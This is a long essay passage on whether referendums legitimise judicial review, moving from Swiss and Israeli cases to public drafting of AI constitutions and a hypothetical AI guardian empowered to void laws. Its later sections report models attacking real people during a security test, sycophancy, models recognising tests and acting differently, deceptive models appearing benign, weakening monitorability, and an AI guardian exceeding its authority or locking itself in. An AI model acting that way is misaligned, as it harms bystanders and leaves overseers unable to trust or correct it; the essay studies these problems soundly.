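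The vote was to some extent a late ratification of the Convention. Women had the vote, the campaign dealt openly with human rights, and the proposal would have penalised the Convention for never having been put to a popular vote, which is the omission at issue here. But the initiative covered a great many treaties. A machinery exporter could vote No to protect trade agreements without caring what judges did about free speech. Nobody asked voters whether a court in Strasbourg should be able to limit a law they had approved themselves. The result is good evidence that most Swiss voters did not want to abandon the Convention, but weaker evidence that they endorse the judges' power under it.

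The Swiss votes also create a problem for premise 4, that past approval still counts for the people whom the court binds today. Anyone who thinks that Ireland's Yes of 1937 still binds the Irish should also think that Switzerland's No of 1939 still binds the Swiss and counts against the form of review they now have. Few people would argue this. Most would say that the 2018 vote is better evidence of what the Swiss accept, because it is recent and living citizens, including women, took part in it. If so, a recent opportunity to refuse matters more than a founding vote, and Ireland's founding vote deserves less credit than the ratification argument gives it.

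### A constitution by 32 votes

Israel's Declaration of Independence of May 1948 promised a constitution by that October. Voters elected an assembly to write one the following January, but it turned itself into the first Knesset, Israel's single-chamber parliament. In 1950 the Knesset decided to produce the constitution in instalments called Basic Laws.

The Knesset passed Basic Law: Human Dignity and Liberty in March 1992 by 32 votes to 21, with one abstention. Of its 120 members, 66 did not vote, and just over a quarter of the full membership supported the law. The law protects life, property, liberty and privacy. Other laws may limit these rights only for a proper purpose and no more than necessary. The text does not expressly let judges void a statute that breaks these conditions. The Knesset can amend the law by an ordinary majority.

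In *Bank Mizrahi*, decided in November 1995, most of the judges on Israel's Supreme Court held that the Basic Laws had constitutional status and that courts could void ordinary statutes that conflicted with them. Lenders had challenged a statute that reduced the debts of farming cooperatives, which the court upheld. Aharon Barak, the court's president, argued that the Knesset makes ordinary laws as a legislature and Basic Laws as the heir of the assembly that voters elected in 1949. Justice Mishael Cheshin denied that the Knesset had inherited the power to make a constitution, and would have accepted one only if the people took some special part in making it, for instance through a referendum.

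On Barak's theory, the power behind a Basic Law comes from the voters through their legislators. But so does the power behind an ordinary statute. If the Knesset passed a speech law by 70 votes to 40, judges could strike it down under a Basic Law that 32 members had supported. The American Bill of Rights raises the same difficulty, but three-quarters of the states had to ratify it. In Israel a single chamber passed both laws, and it could have passed the superior one with few members present.

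At first, an Israeli who disliked a ruling had an unusually good remedy. A bare majority of the Knesset could amend the Basic Law and restore the statute the court had struck down, so her vote at the next election could still affect the outcome, much as a British voter's can under the Human Rights Act. Although Israelis had never approved review, it did less harm to democracy there than in countries where citizens had approved it and then found it nearly impossible to change.

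### The judges and the amendment

In January 2023, Yariv Levin, the justice minister in a new coalition led by Benjamin Netanyahu, announced a plan to give the governing majority control over judicial appointments and to let 61 members of the Knesset override a court ruling. Hundreds of thousands demonstrated against the plan over the following months, and large crowds rallied in its favour. A Hebrew translation of Waldron's 2006 article appeared in Israel that year. His argument did not clearly help either side, because the demonstrators doubted that his assumptions held under a coalition trying to remove checks on itself.

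The Knesset passed one part of the plan in July 2023 by 64 to 0, while the opposition boycotted the vote. This amendment to Basic Law: The Judiciary stopped courts from voiding decisions of the cabinet and ministers as extremely unreasonable. It did not change the courts' power to review statutes.

On 1 January 2024 the Supreme Court, sitting with all fifteen judges, struck down the amendment by 8 to 7. It had never before voided part of a Basic Law. Twelve of the judges held that the court could review even Basic Laws in extreme cases, because the Knesset may not destroy Israel's core character as a Jewish and democratic state.

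The ruling weakened the remedy Israelis had relied on. If judges may void an amendment, citizens can no longer be certain that any vote will reverse a court decision. The loss is limited, since the court reserved the power for extreme cases, and an amendment to protect a law against racial hatred would very probably survive. But the judges also decide which cases are extreme, and they split almost evenly on this one.

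Both sides had a conflict of interest, because the coalition was removing a check on its own ministers and the judges were ruling on a limit to their own power. In Ireland, voters would have decided on an amendment of this kind, but Israel has no established procedure for putting a constitutional dispute to its citizens. A country that never voted on judicial review may not have a problem for decades, but it is badly placed when the judges and the legislature each claim the last word and neither can show that the people gave it to them.

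### Can acceptance replace a vote?

In *Bank Mizrahi*, Barak argued that the Knesset could make a constitution without a popular vote because Israeli parties, legislators, judges and scholars had long treated it as able to do so. He drew partly on the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that every legal system rests on a rule of recognition, a shared practice by which officials identify valid law. This rule exists because officials follow it, and nobody has to enact it.

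The Knesset's conduct gave him some support. In 1994 a newly elected Knesset amended the law on human dignity and replaced a companion law on freedom of occupation. The replacement included a clause that lets 61 members pass a statute that conflicts with that freedom and can last up to four years. Such a clause makes sense only if courts could otherwise void the statute, so the Knesset of 1994 evidently knew that judges might do so, whatever the 32 members had understood in 1992.

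The argument is attractive beyond Israel. West Germany's 1949 constitution was put to the state parliaments but not to a referendum, yet Germans came to regard it as their own. Acceptance also includes citizens born later more easily than a founding vote does, because they can accept the constitution themselves.

But acceptance in Hart's sense depends mainly on what officials do, and ordinary citizens need only obey. A settled practice among judges and legislators can explain why a ruling is valid law without showing that anyone counted citizens' opinions equally. Nobody counts acceptance the way officials count votes in a referendum, so both sides can claim it. In 2023 the court's defenders could point to the crowds in the streets, and the coalition could point to the 64 seats it had won two months before Levin announced his plan.

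Israel's Supreme Court protects some people who cannot vote in Israel. In 2020 it struck down a law that would have let the state take private Palestinian land in the West Bank on which settlers had built homes. The landowners, like the asylum-seekers and prisoners in Britain, could not have voted in a referendum on review, so neither ratification nor acceptance by Israelis strengthens the landowners' case for review.

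By the summer of 2026 even officials no longer shared a practice of following the High Court's rulings. In *Israel spirals into unprecendented constitutional crisis*, Eichner (2026) reported that ministers had voted unanimously not to recognise the actions of a broadcasting regulator's council that the court had restored to office. In *Israel crisis expands as opposition cries 'anarchy,' Herzog warns against defiance*, Nerozzi (2026) reported that President Isaac Herzog called noncompliance a "red line". In *Israel’s constitutional crisis deepens as 10 explosive petitions await High Court rulings*, Bandel (2026) listed further cases that might lead to clashes, including one about the committee that selects judges. On Hart's theory, this kind of defiance does more damage than any demonstration because a rule of recognition lasts only while officials follow it.

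Israel's October 2026 election was inconclusive. On 17 November, parties led by Gadi Eisenkot, Netanyahu's main rival, elected Matan Kahana as the new Knesset speaker, with 66 votes to another candidate's 52 (The Straits Times, *Eisenkot-led bloc replaces Netanyahu ally as Knesset speaker*, 2026). The next day, the Knesset gave preliminary approval to a bill that would repeal the previous coalition's overhaul of judicial selection (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates*, 2026).

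In *Israel needs a 'Thin Constitution' to end the battle over judicial reform* (The Jerusalem Post), Yedidia Stern welcomed Kahana's promise that the Knesset would comply with court rulings "without question". The outgoing speaker had believed that the Knesset need not obey rulings it considered unlawful. If the legislature's obedience can change with its speaker, its acceptance of review is too unstable to substitute for a popular vote. Eleven days after Kahana's election, Israel still had no new government, and Levin was warning that everything his opponents repealed would return "with greater force".

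Stern discusses one way of involving voters without a referendum. The previous Knesset delayed some of its laws from taking effect until after the election. Stern's colleague Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov suggests treating such a delay as an invitation to the next Knesset to repeal the law in light of the election results. This would let citizens react before a constitutional change affected them, a chance they did not have in 1992. But the election would also be about every other issue, and the 2026 result did not even make clear who should govern.

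Israel clearly satisfies only the first of the ratification argument's five premises. Its people may choose their form of government, but they have never voted on strong review, the 1992 text did not plainly include it, and later citizens have no earlier approval to inherit. This is a different wrong from the one done to Swiss women in 1939. All Israeli citizens can complain that they were never asked, but none can complain of being ranked below fellow citizens at the founding, because none were left out of a vote that others had.

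A referendum could fix that. Stern wants a "thin" constitution, limited to the structure of government and adopted by broad consensus. If the Knesset agreed on one and put it to the voters, they could decide who has the last word without also approving a list of rights. Their answer would therefore be clearer than Ireland's was in 1937. A Yes to strong review would give the judges the authority they now have to infer from other people's behaviour. An Israeli who supported a law that the judges later struck down could no longer say that nobody had asked her about the court, but her opinion of the law would still count for less than the judges' opinion.

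## Public drafting of principles for AI models

Israelis have never voted on judicial review, but they elect the legislators who could call a referendum on it. People who use AI models such as Claude and ChatGPT don't elect anyone at the companies that write the models' rules. In 2023 one of those companies, Anthropic, took part in an experiment in which about a thousand Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them. This is the closest that rules for AI systems have come to popular ratification, though it was more like a consultation than a referendum.

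### A constitution for a language model

An AI "constitution" is a written set of principles that developers use to train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. In Anthropic's original 2022 method, a model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an AI model picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution, for instance the more respectful one. After many comparisons, developers train the model to respond more like the chosen responses.

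AI models can be trained on a written constitution or, by an older method, on people's comparisons of their responses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than a mass of choices by hired raters. A constitution also gives people something to vote on. But when a court voids a statute under a country's constitution, officials stop applying it, whereas principles used in training only make some responses more likely than others.

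### What a thousand Americans wrote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the company's tools did not track it. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, since pilot runs without that filter had produced poor data.

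Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote Agree, Disagree or Pass on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of which came from principles in Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants normally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

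Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They rejected as irrelevant a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give the model that ability. This was a sensible technical judgment, but it meant that the researchers decided which demands were in scope.

A statement needed much more than a simple majority to get in, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. Software sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own text. This put the cut-off at 0.723. Since neither share can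 be more than 1, a statement needed the agreement of at least 72 percent of each group.

This formula protects the smaller group by giving its members' votes more weight. Suppose the groups have 600 and 300 members. If 95 percent of the larger group and 65 percent of the smaller one support a statement, it has 85 percent support overall, but it scores 0.62 and is rejected. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74 and is accepted. When both groups support a statement equally, one more Agree vote in the smaller group raises the score twice as much as one in the larger. Weighting votes this way may be a good way to find common ground, but it departs from the equal counting that Waldron admires in majority rule.

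The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. About half of the concepts in the resulting public text also appeared in Anthropic's own text, which drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public text put more emphasis on impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities. It also described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

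Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model and Anthropic's version scored almost the same on a general knowledge test (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while Anthropic's version declined to answer.

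The public model's answers to political survey questions were also slightly less likely to match those of Americans of any ideology. The researchers think this was because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial assistant, not one that shared their politics, so this is arguably a success.

The researchers acknowledge that none of these tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

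### What Anthropic did next

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one clause of the public text to train a model it released. The text did not become the constitution of the company's commercial models.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude without first holding a public vote. Anthropic's staff wrote it, with the philosopher Amanda Askell as the lead author. Anthropic explained in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) that the document mostly gives reasons for how Claude should behave, whereas the earlier one listed separate principles.

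*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, calls Anthropic's constitution for Claude thoughtful but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at will. The document tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, but no outside body can hold the company to it. The essay compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king whose tolerant policies depended on his remaining in charge. A public vote on the text would not by itself answer this criticism, because the company could still rewrite the text after the public approved it.

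### Abiri's case for public authorship

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri wants the public, rather than companies, to write the principles for AI models. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which concerns what gives anyone the right to set those objectives. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis if the people subject to it did not accept that whoever set its objectives had the right to do so. Abiri's example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about posts on the company's platforms. Such a board can improve how a company moderates speech, but it cannot justify the company's power to moderate it.

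Abiri's solution, first set out in *Public constitutional AI* (2025), is for a political community to adopt rules in public, publish them with its reasons, and renew or amend them through public procedures. Legislatures or agencies could adopt the rules for government systems, and regulators could supervise industry codes for private companies. Panels of representative citizens could deliberate on the content, and the adopting body would have to accept their proposals or justify departing from them. Abiri would require this only for systems that significantly affect speech, opportunities or legal outcomes, and warns that public authorship becomes merely ceremonial without credible representation and a duty to respond.

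The proposal is stronger than the 2023 experiment because it relies on institutions that citizens already elect or can hold to account. But Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is exercised rightfully, and people can hold that belief even where citizens' judgments don't count equally. Abiri cites research in China which found that people were more accepting even of online censorship when it took proper legal form. Public acceptance therefore cannot show that citizens have been treated as equals, and it offers little comfort to a citizen who rejects the system.

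Abiri also demands contestation, which does more for the citizen who voted Yes and dislikes a later decision. A person affected by an AI system's decision should be able to challenge it, have someone impartial reconsider it, and get a remedy, and recurring challenges should lead to changes in the rules. This gives the citizen a way to contest the decision, which a vote on the text alone would not.

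### Consultation and binding decisions

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for judging how much power a company or government has handed over. They call it the Democracy Levels framework:

| Level | How the rules for an AI system come about |
|---|---|
| **L0** | The company decides alone. |
| **L1** | A public process gives advice, which the company interprets as it wishes. |
| **L2** | A public process produces finished rules. They take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand. |
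| **L3** | The public's rules bind the company, which has no veto. |
| **L4** | A binding process starts automatically when a set condition arises. |
| **L5** | Public institutions also decide when and how to hold such processes. |

Ovadya and colleagues place the 2023 experiment at L1. To reach L2, Anthropic would have had to set rules in advance for editing and rejecting participants' statements. To reach L3, it would have had to commit to adopting the result. Ireland's 1937 plebiscite was binding in this sense, and Michigan's recurring question about a convention resembles L4.

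At L1, the participants' votes may count equally, but the company's judgment still prevails over all of them. A person who learns that Anthropic used one clause out of dozens has much the same complaint as the citizen whose speech law the court struck down.

A higher level would not answer everyone's complaint. The Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts count as L4 because they regularly bind Meta, although the board was not designed to represent the public. Similarly, if Anthropic had bound itself to the 2023 text, it would have transferred power to about one American adult in 260,000. Other American adults and all users abroad would have had no more say than before. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess representation separately from the level. They also suggest a binding decision could last for a fixed term, such as two years, which would help people who come of age after the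 vote.

The equal-respect objection is much weaker for ordinary AI models than for courts, because someone who dislikes a chatbot's principles can often switch to another chatbot, whereas nobody can opt out of a supreme court's rulings. Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should make most choices about AI for themselves, but point out that some uses affect third parties and that switching can be difficult. The objection would apply fully only to a system whose decisions bind everyone.

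### What a vote on the text would settle

If voters did approve a text in a referendum and the company had to adopt it, they would have chosen the words. They might then disagree about what the words mean, as people do with a bill of rights. The public text of 2023 includes the instruction to be "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". Two citizens of the imagined republic could both vote for that and then ask the model whether a law against stirring up racial hatred violates free speech. One might think an unbiased response sets out both sides, while the other might think it is biased to present a bad argument as equal to a good one.

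Huang and colleagues recognise that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. Their participants voted on each statement separately and saw no examples of a model's behaviour. Nobody asked them what the model should do when the friendliest response was not the most accurate one, so such conflicts were resolved during training without their input.

More specific principles would leave fewer questions open. *C3AI* cites research in which a few general principles were enough to make a model relatively harmless, but specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. But people agree more easily on general principles, so a text that wins broad support may leave most of the hard decisions to the developers.

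People who vote Yes on a text can be disappointed by a court ruling because the judges read the text differently than they do. If the text is meant to govern a trained model, they can be disappointed even when everyone agrees on what it requires, because the model may not follow it.

### How far models follow their texts

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against rules published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The study used 20 generated prompts for each of 118 statements in those rules, and AI models judged whether the responses complied. When a company's own model judged, Anthropic's model complied with its company's rules in about 82 percent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 percent and Google's in 64 percent.

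The researchers chose prompts to produce violations as well as compliance, so these rates don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. Google's low score may be partly because its rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research project. All the models are now old. The study is still good evidence that publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it.

Some of the apparent failures came from bad drafting. OpenAI's rules told its models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. Several models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, and the judges marked them down for it. Most people voting for such a rule would presumably have wanted the instructions. Anyone voting on such rules therefore has to worry that a model will follow the text too literally, as well as that it will ignore it.

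A model's behaviour can also change while its published rules stay the same. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more inclined to flatter users, contrary to the company's rules. Voters who had approved those rules in a March referendum would have been judging a model that behaved differently from the updated one.

More recent evidence concerns far more serious conduct than flattery. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.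 Their results show why a voter should not rely on a model's own account of what it would do, although they were not scoring Mythos 5 against its constitution.

### Models that suspect a test

A cautious voter could rely on test results instead of the text only if a model behaves in tests as it does in use, and models are increasingly able to recognise tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. The model disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent.

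A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the company's own figures for Mythos 5.2, a later version of Mythos 5. Analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice it made in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The choices may have been harmless, but cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much they changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

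*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and fell when they strengthened it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could appear benign in tests and act differently afterwards.

Suppose a model breaks an important rule in 1 percent of the cases it classifies as likely tests and in 10 percent of all others. If it classifies 80 percent of test cases as likely tests, testers will record violations in about 2.8 percent of all test cases. If it classifies only 10 percent of real cases that way, it will break the rule in about 9 percent of all real cases. Voters would have approved a system that breaks the rule more than three times as often as they had been told.

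Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may treat real people as simulated. In the AISI simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thought nobody was real.

Voters have imperfect information about judges too. The Irish approved a court in 1937 without knowing who would sit on it decades later, and a nominee who seems careful at a hearing can turn out to be bold on the bench. But judges rule in public and give reasons, so citizens can compare what they were promised with what they got. The equivalent for an AI model would be a reliable record of its behaviour in use, which is becoming harder to obtain. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026)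 reports that several properties that let monitors catch a model's bad behaviour are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

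## A referendum on a binding AI guardian

The equal-respect objection would apply fully to an AI system that could void a legislature's laws. Suppose the voters of the imagined republic had chosen such a system instead of nine judges. The ballot asked whether to adopt a bill of rights and give an AI guardian final legal power to void any statute it judged to violate those rights. After a fair campaign, 75 percent of the electorate voted, and 60 percent of those voters said Yes. Years later the legislature makes it a crime to stir up racial hatred in public. The guardian rules that the law violates freedom of speech and publishes its reasons, and officials stop enforcing the law.

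Yes voters made up 45 percent of the electorate (60 percent of the 75 percent who voted). Another 30 percent voted No, and 25 percent did not vote. This is a somewhat stronger mandate than Ireland's courts received in 1937, when 38.6 percent of registered voters said Yes on almost the same turnout.

Some voters might well support the idea. IE University in Madrid reported in 2021 that 51 percent of the Europeans it surveyed favoured giving some seats in national parliaments to an algorithm. About two-thirds of Spanish respondents agreed, while 69 percent of British respondents disagreed. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, so opinion may have changed a lot since. Respondents were also considering an algorithm with only a few seats, which other members could outvote, so their answers may not carry over to a guardian that nobody could outvote.

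### The four complainants again

Defenders of the guardian can tell the No voter, as a court's defenders would, that she had an equal vote and lost. They can add that when five judges overrule her, five of her fellow citizens have far more influence over the speech law than she has. The guardian is not a citizen, so when it rules, no citizen has any influence over the speech law and none is raised above another.

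She could reply that people don't have an equal say just because they all have no influence. She wanted her judgment to count, and it counts no more under a machine that disregards everyone's views than under judges who disregard most people's. Someone also had to choose the data the guardian learned from, write the instructions for its training and decide when it was ready. If a company did this, a few of its employees may have had more influence over the speech law than any judge, without having to sign a written opinion as judges do.

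The strength of the Yes voter's complaint depends on what he saw before the vote. During the campaign, voters could put thousands of imaginary statutes to the guardian and read its rulings. They could not test a new court this way, because future judges will not say how they would rule on a particular law, and many of those who will sit on the court in thirty years are still at school. If the guardian voided a racial hatred law in one of these trials and he voted Yes anyway, he has less to complain about than someone who voted for a court. But a model may behave differently in use than in tests. If the guardian upheld such laws in every trial and voided one only after the vote, his complaint is stronger, because it no longer behaves as it did when he approved it.

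The third complainant had lived in the republic for years but was not yet a citizen, so she could not vote in the referendum. She is a citizen now, and if the voters had chosen a court, she could at least support politicians who promised to appoint different judges. Kis relies on this link between judges and elections when he writes that judges' authority has an "impeccably democratic genealogy", since elected officials appoint them. The guardian has no such link to later elections unless elected officials choose its new versions.

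The person born later objects to both institutions because other people's approval cannot stand in for his. With a court, he can at least expect the membership to change. If nine judges serve eighteen years each, one leaves every two years on average, and most of the court is new after ten years. If nobody replaces the guardian, it may interpret the text in his old age just as it did before he was born.

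### May a majority hand over this power?

Charles sets a condition on which issues a majority may delegate. A guardian that rules only on a bill of rights would decide the same issues as a court, so if a court meets this condition, the guardian does too. Charles thinks a majority could not give an independent board the final say on all environmental questions, because those are matters of general policy. But if the bill of rights includes a right to a healthy environment, the guardian might decide many environmental questions, and it would also decide the limits of its own authority.

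Courts can also expand their role, but Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the pressure to expand would be much greater with an AI system far more capable than any human institution. Legislators who saw it doing well on one subject might choose to give it others. In a pandemic or a financial crash it might exceed its authority, and if that worked, people would probably approve it afterwards. Because problems in government are connected, it could also keep finding other subjects that affected its own.

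Voters could authorise every step and still end up with an arrangement they would have rejected at the start. Charles considers a similar objection, that a series of legitimate decisions might produce an elected dictatorship. He answers, tentatively, that at least one of them would probably violate his conditions. Even if he is right, somebody would have to notice the violation at the time and have the power to stop it.

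The guardian might come closer than a court to meeting Charles's standard of fairness, which is that the result would be the same if the litigants changed places. Nobody can test human judges for this properly, because they cannot forget a case and hear it again. Officials could give the guardian the same case a thousand times and switch the litigants' names, races and positions. But the citizen who supports the speech law is not a litigant, so this kind of fairness would not help her.

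Unlike Charles's ideal judges, the guardian, or at least its makers, would have a stake in some important cases. The legislature might require AI companies to open their training records, or shorten the guardian's term. If someone challenged the law, the guardian would rule on it. Judges have the same conflict of interest when they rule on their own powers, as Israel's did in January 2024. The republic could send every case about AI to human judges, but someone would still have to decide which cases were about AI.

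### Who chooses the next version

As Kis suggests, legislators can influence a court by revising a law and waiting for some judges to change sides. This works best with several judges, because lawyers can persuade them one at a time and they eventually retire. A single AI guardian has no majority to shift. It might accept a narrower speech law, but if its operators reset it before every case, years of public argument would affect its rulings only if someone presented those arguments again.

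The republic would probably have to replace the model from time to time, because people would find ways to trick an old one. But as Rost points out, replacing a non-human decision-maker is not much like replacing an official. Installing a new model is like replacing all nine judges on a court at once, whereas when one judge retires, the other eight remain, and the newcomer changes the result only where they are closely divided.

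Suppose that the old and new models agree on 95 percent of the statutes that people have challenged. If the guardian has ruled on 400 statutes, 20 of them would now come out the other way, and the speech law might be one of them. Whether the new model is still what the voters approved depends on what they thought they were approving:

- If they approved a particular system after watching its trials, a new version needs a new vote.
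- If they approved only the text, any system that reads it in good faith will do. But reasonable people disagree about how to read it.
- If they approved a method of choosing versions, the guardian is more like a court, and whoever runs the method has a power like that of appointing judges. Each choice would matter far more than a single judicial appointment.

The republic could run both versions of the guardian on every past case, publish the differences and let voters reject the change. Voters would then be arguing about twenty named laws, and they would know far more than citizens usually do when a new judge joins a court.

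### A guardian that does not age

If nobody replaced the guardian, its power could long outlast the people who approved it. If adults' ages were spread evenly from 18 to 80 and everyone died at 80, the surviving Yes voters would fall from 45 percent of the electorate to about 33 percent after sixteen years, 22.5 percent after thirty-one, and zero after sixty-two. By then a court would also have lost all its original judges, but the guardian might not have changed.

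*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study on the website of the research organisation Forethought, explains how AI could make an institution last. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. A text on its own preserves its writers' words but not how they would have applied them. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new technology, for example. An AI system could discuss hard cases with the founders at length, and later generations could then ask it about cases the founders never considered.

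Keeping several copies would protect the system from damage. Suppose three machines each have an independent 1 percent chance of corrupting a piece of data, and the system uses the majority result. The chance of an error falls to about 1 in 3,400, or about 1 in 100,000 with five machines. If the copies are in different places, a single fire or earthquake cannot destroy them all.

Copying prevents some changes but not all, because a system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might alter its values. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting fresh copies of the original system for important decisions, telling them the facts in different ways and having them discuss the case. Less experienced copies could also supervise more experienced ones. If a question kept causing trouble, the institution could settle on a safe answer and keep its systems away from the question. An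 extremely cautious institution could even halt progress in philosophy. This would be a poor way to protect rights, since people have often come to understand rights better by reopening questions earlier generations thought settled.

Courts change their positions partly because their members change, as the US Supreme Court did on abortion. *AGI and Lock-in* gives mixed evidence on how much ageing matters for governments. It cites one view that succession was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but also an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Ageing probably matters more for judges with life tenure, who rarely lose their posts in any other way.

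Courts also depend on officials who can refuse to obey, as Israeli ministers did in 2026. This is why Elster doubted that a constitution binds a people as the rope bound Ulysses to the mast. An automated state could make a constitution bind more like that rope. If AI systems paid benefits, issued licences and kept police records, and all followed the guardian's list of valid laws, officials would have little chance to disobey. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a similar point about coups, which become much harder if a regime no longer needs human supporters. Defying a court is usually wrong, but the possibility of defiance gives judges a reason to avoid rulings that a country would not tolerate.

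*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution with enough power to defend itself could last for millions of years. The paper claims that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and assumes that engineers learn to give AI systems reliable goals. The guardian in the example is much weaker, since it has only legal power and human officials carry out its rulings. Making it permanent would take further steps that the voters did not approve.

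The same technology could also protect voters' power to change the guardian. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it may be good for an institution to resist all sources of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes. An AI system could be built to make sure a vote on the guardian takes place on time and officials respect the result.

### Authorising decisions that people cannot follow

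In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines an AI system called Landru that proposes better policies than politicians do. Politicians follow its advice for years, until one of them goes against it, with bad results. The citizens are outraged and vote in a referendum to let Landru make every decision. Slater assumes that Landru governs well and responds to what people want, but argues that the citizens have still lost something.

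Slater compares them with an employer who lets an assistant make important decisions. The assistant does nothing wrong and may choose exactly what the employer would have chosen, but the employer has still not made the decisions. Following the philosopher Ben Colburn, Slater thinks people are autonomous when they shape their own lives and are responsible for the result. A whole people cannot do this by voting once. They have to authorise decisions regularly and know enough about them to share responsibility for them.

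On this view, a vote can authorise an AI system's decisions if votes recur and people can learn the reasons for those decisions. Not everyone has to be able to follow the explanation, as long as some people understand it and can explain it to the rest. Slater does not specify how often to hold the votes, but mentions a society that votes every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. Someone who turned eighteen just after one vote would be nearly sixty-eight at the next, which is hard to reconcile with Slater's view that the public needs more than an occasional say.

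Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, are more doubtful that people could give informed consent. They argue that AI systems that summarise what a population wants should not replace voting. Anyone can see how a ballot counts, but it is hard to check how a language model weighs what people tell it. A model can also produce plausible reasons for almost any decision, and it bears no moral responsibility for them. Judges sometimes rationalise too, but people can hold them to the principles they profess.

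Someone who votes for the guardian needs to understand its reasons because she has few other ways to predict what she is agreeing to, which is decades of rulings on laws that nobody has written yet. Patients can consent to anaesthetics that even doctors do not fully understand, but they are agreeing to a single operation with known risks.

Whether anyone could give her those reasons depends on whether the reasoning is opaque or incomprehensible, a distinction Rost draws. Reasoning is opaque when people lack access to it or the tools to inspect it. For example, in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, even though its developer kept the method secret. People could have understood the program if they had been able to see it. Reasoning is incomprehensible when people could inspect all of it and still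 not follow it.

Rost expects a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, to be incomprehensible, because it would lose its advantage if it could use only arguments that humans can follow. That may be too pessimistic, since many arguments are hard to find but easy to check. The republic could let the guardian void a law only on grounds that a panel of lawyers could follow and restate in their own words. Some bad laws would survive because the guardian could not explain what was wrong with them. The panel could judge whether the published reasons were good, but not whether they had actually produced the ruling.

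Its defenders could give up on explanation and justify the guardian by its results. Rost calls this the strongest case for AI government. The philosopher Joseph Raz, for example, held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons that already apply to them. People could then judge the guardian by its record, much as they judge a central bank by the inflation rate.

Protecting rights has no agreed measure of success comparable to the inflation rate. Supporters of the speech law would count the ruling against it as a failure, and opponents would count it as a success. Courts have this problem too, but Rost adds that if an AI guardian were far more intelligent than its overseers, it might be the only one able to tell whether they were measuring its success properly.

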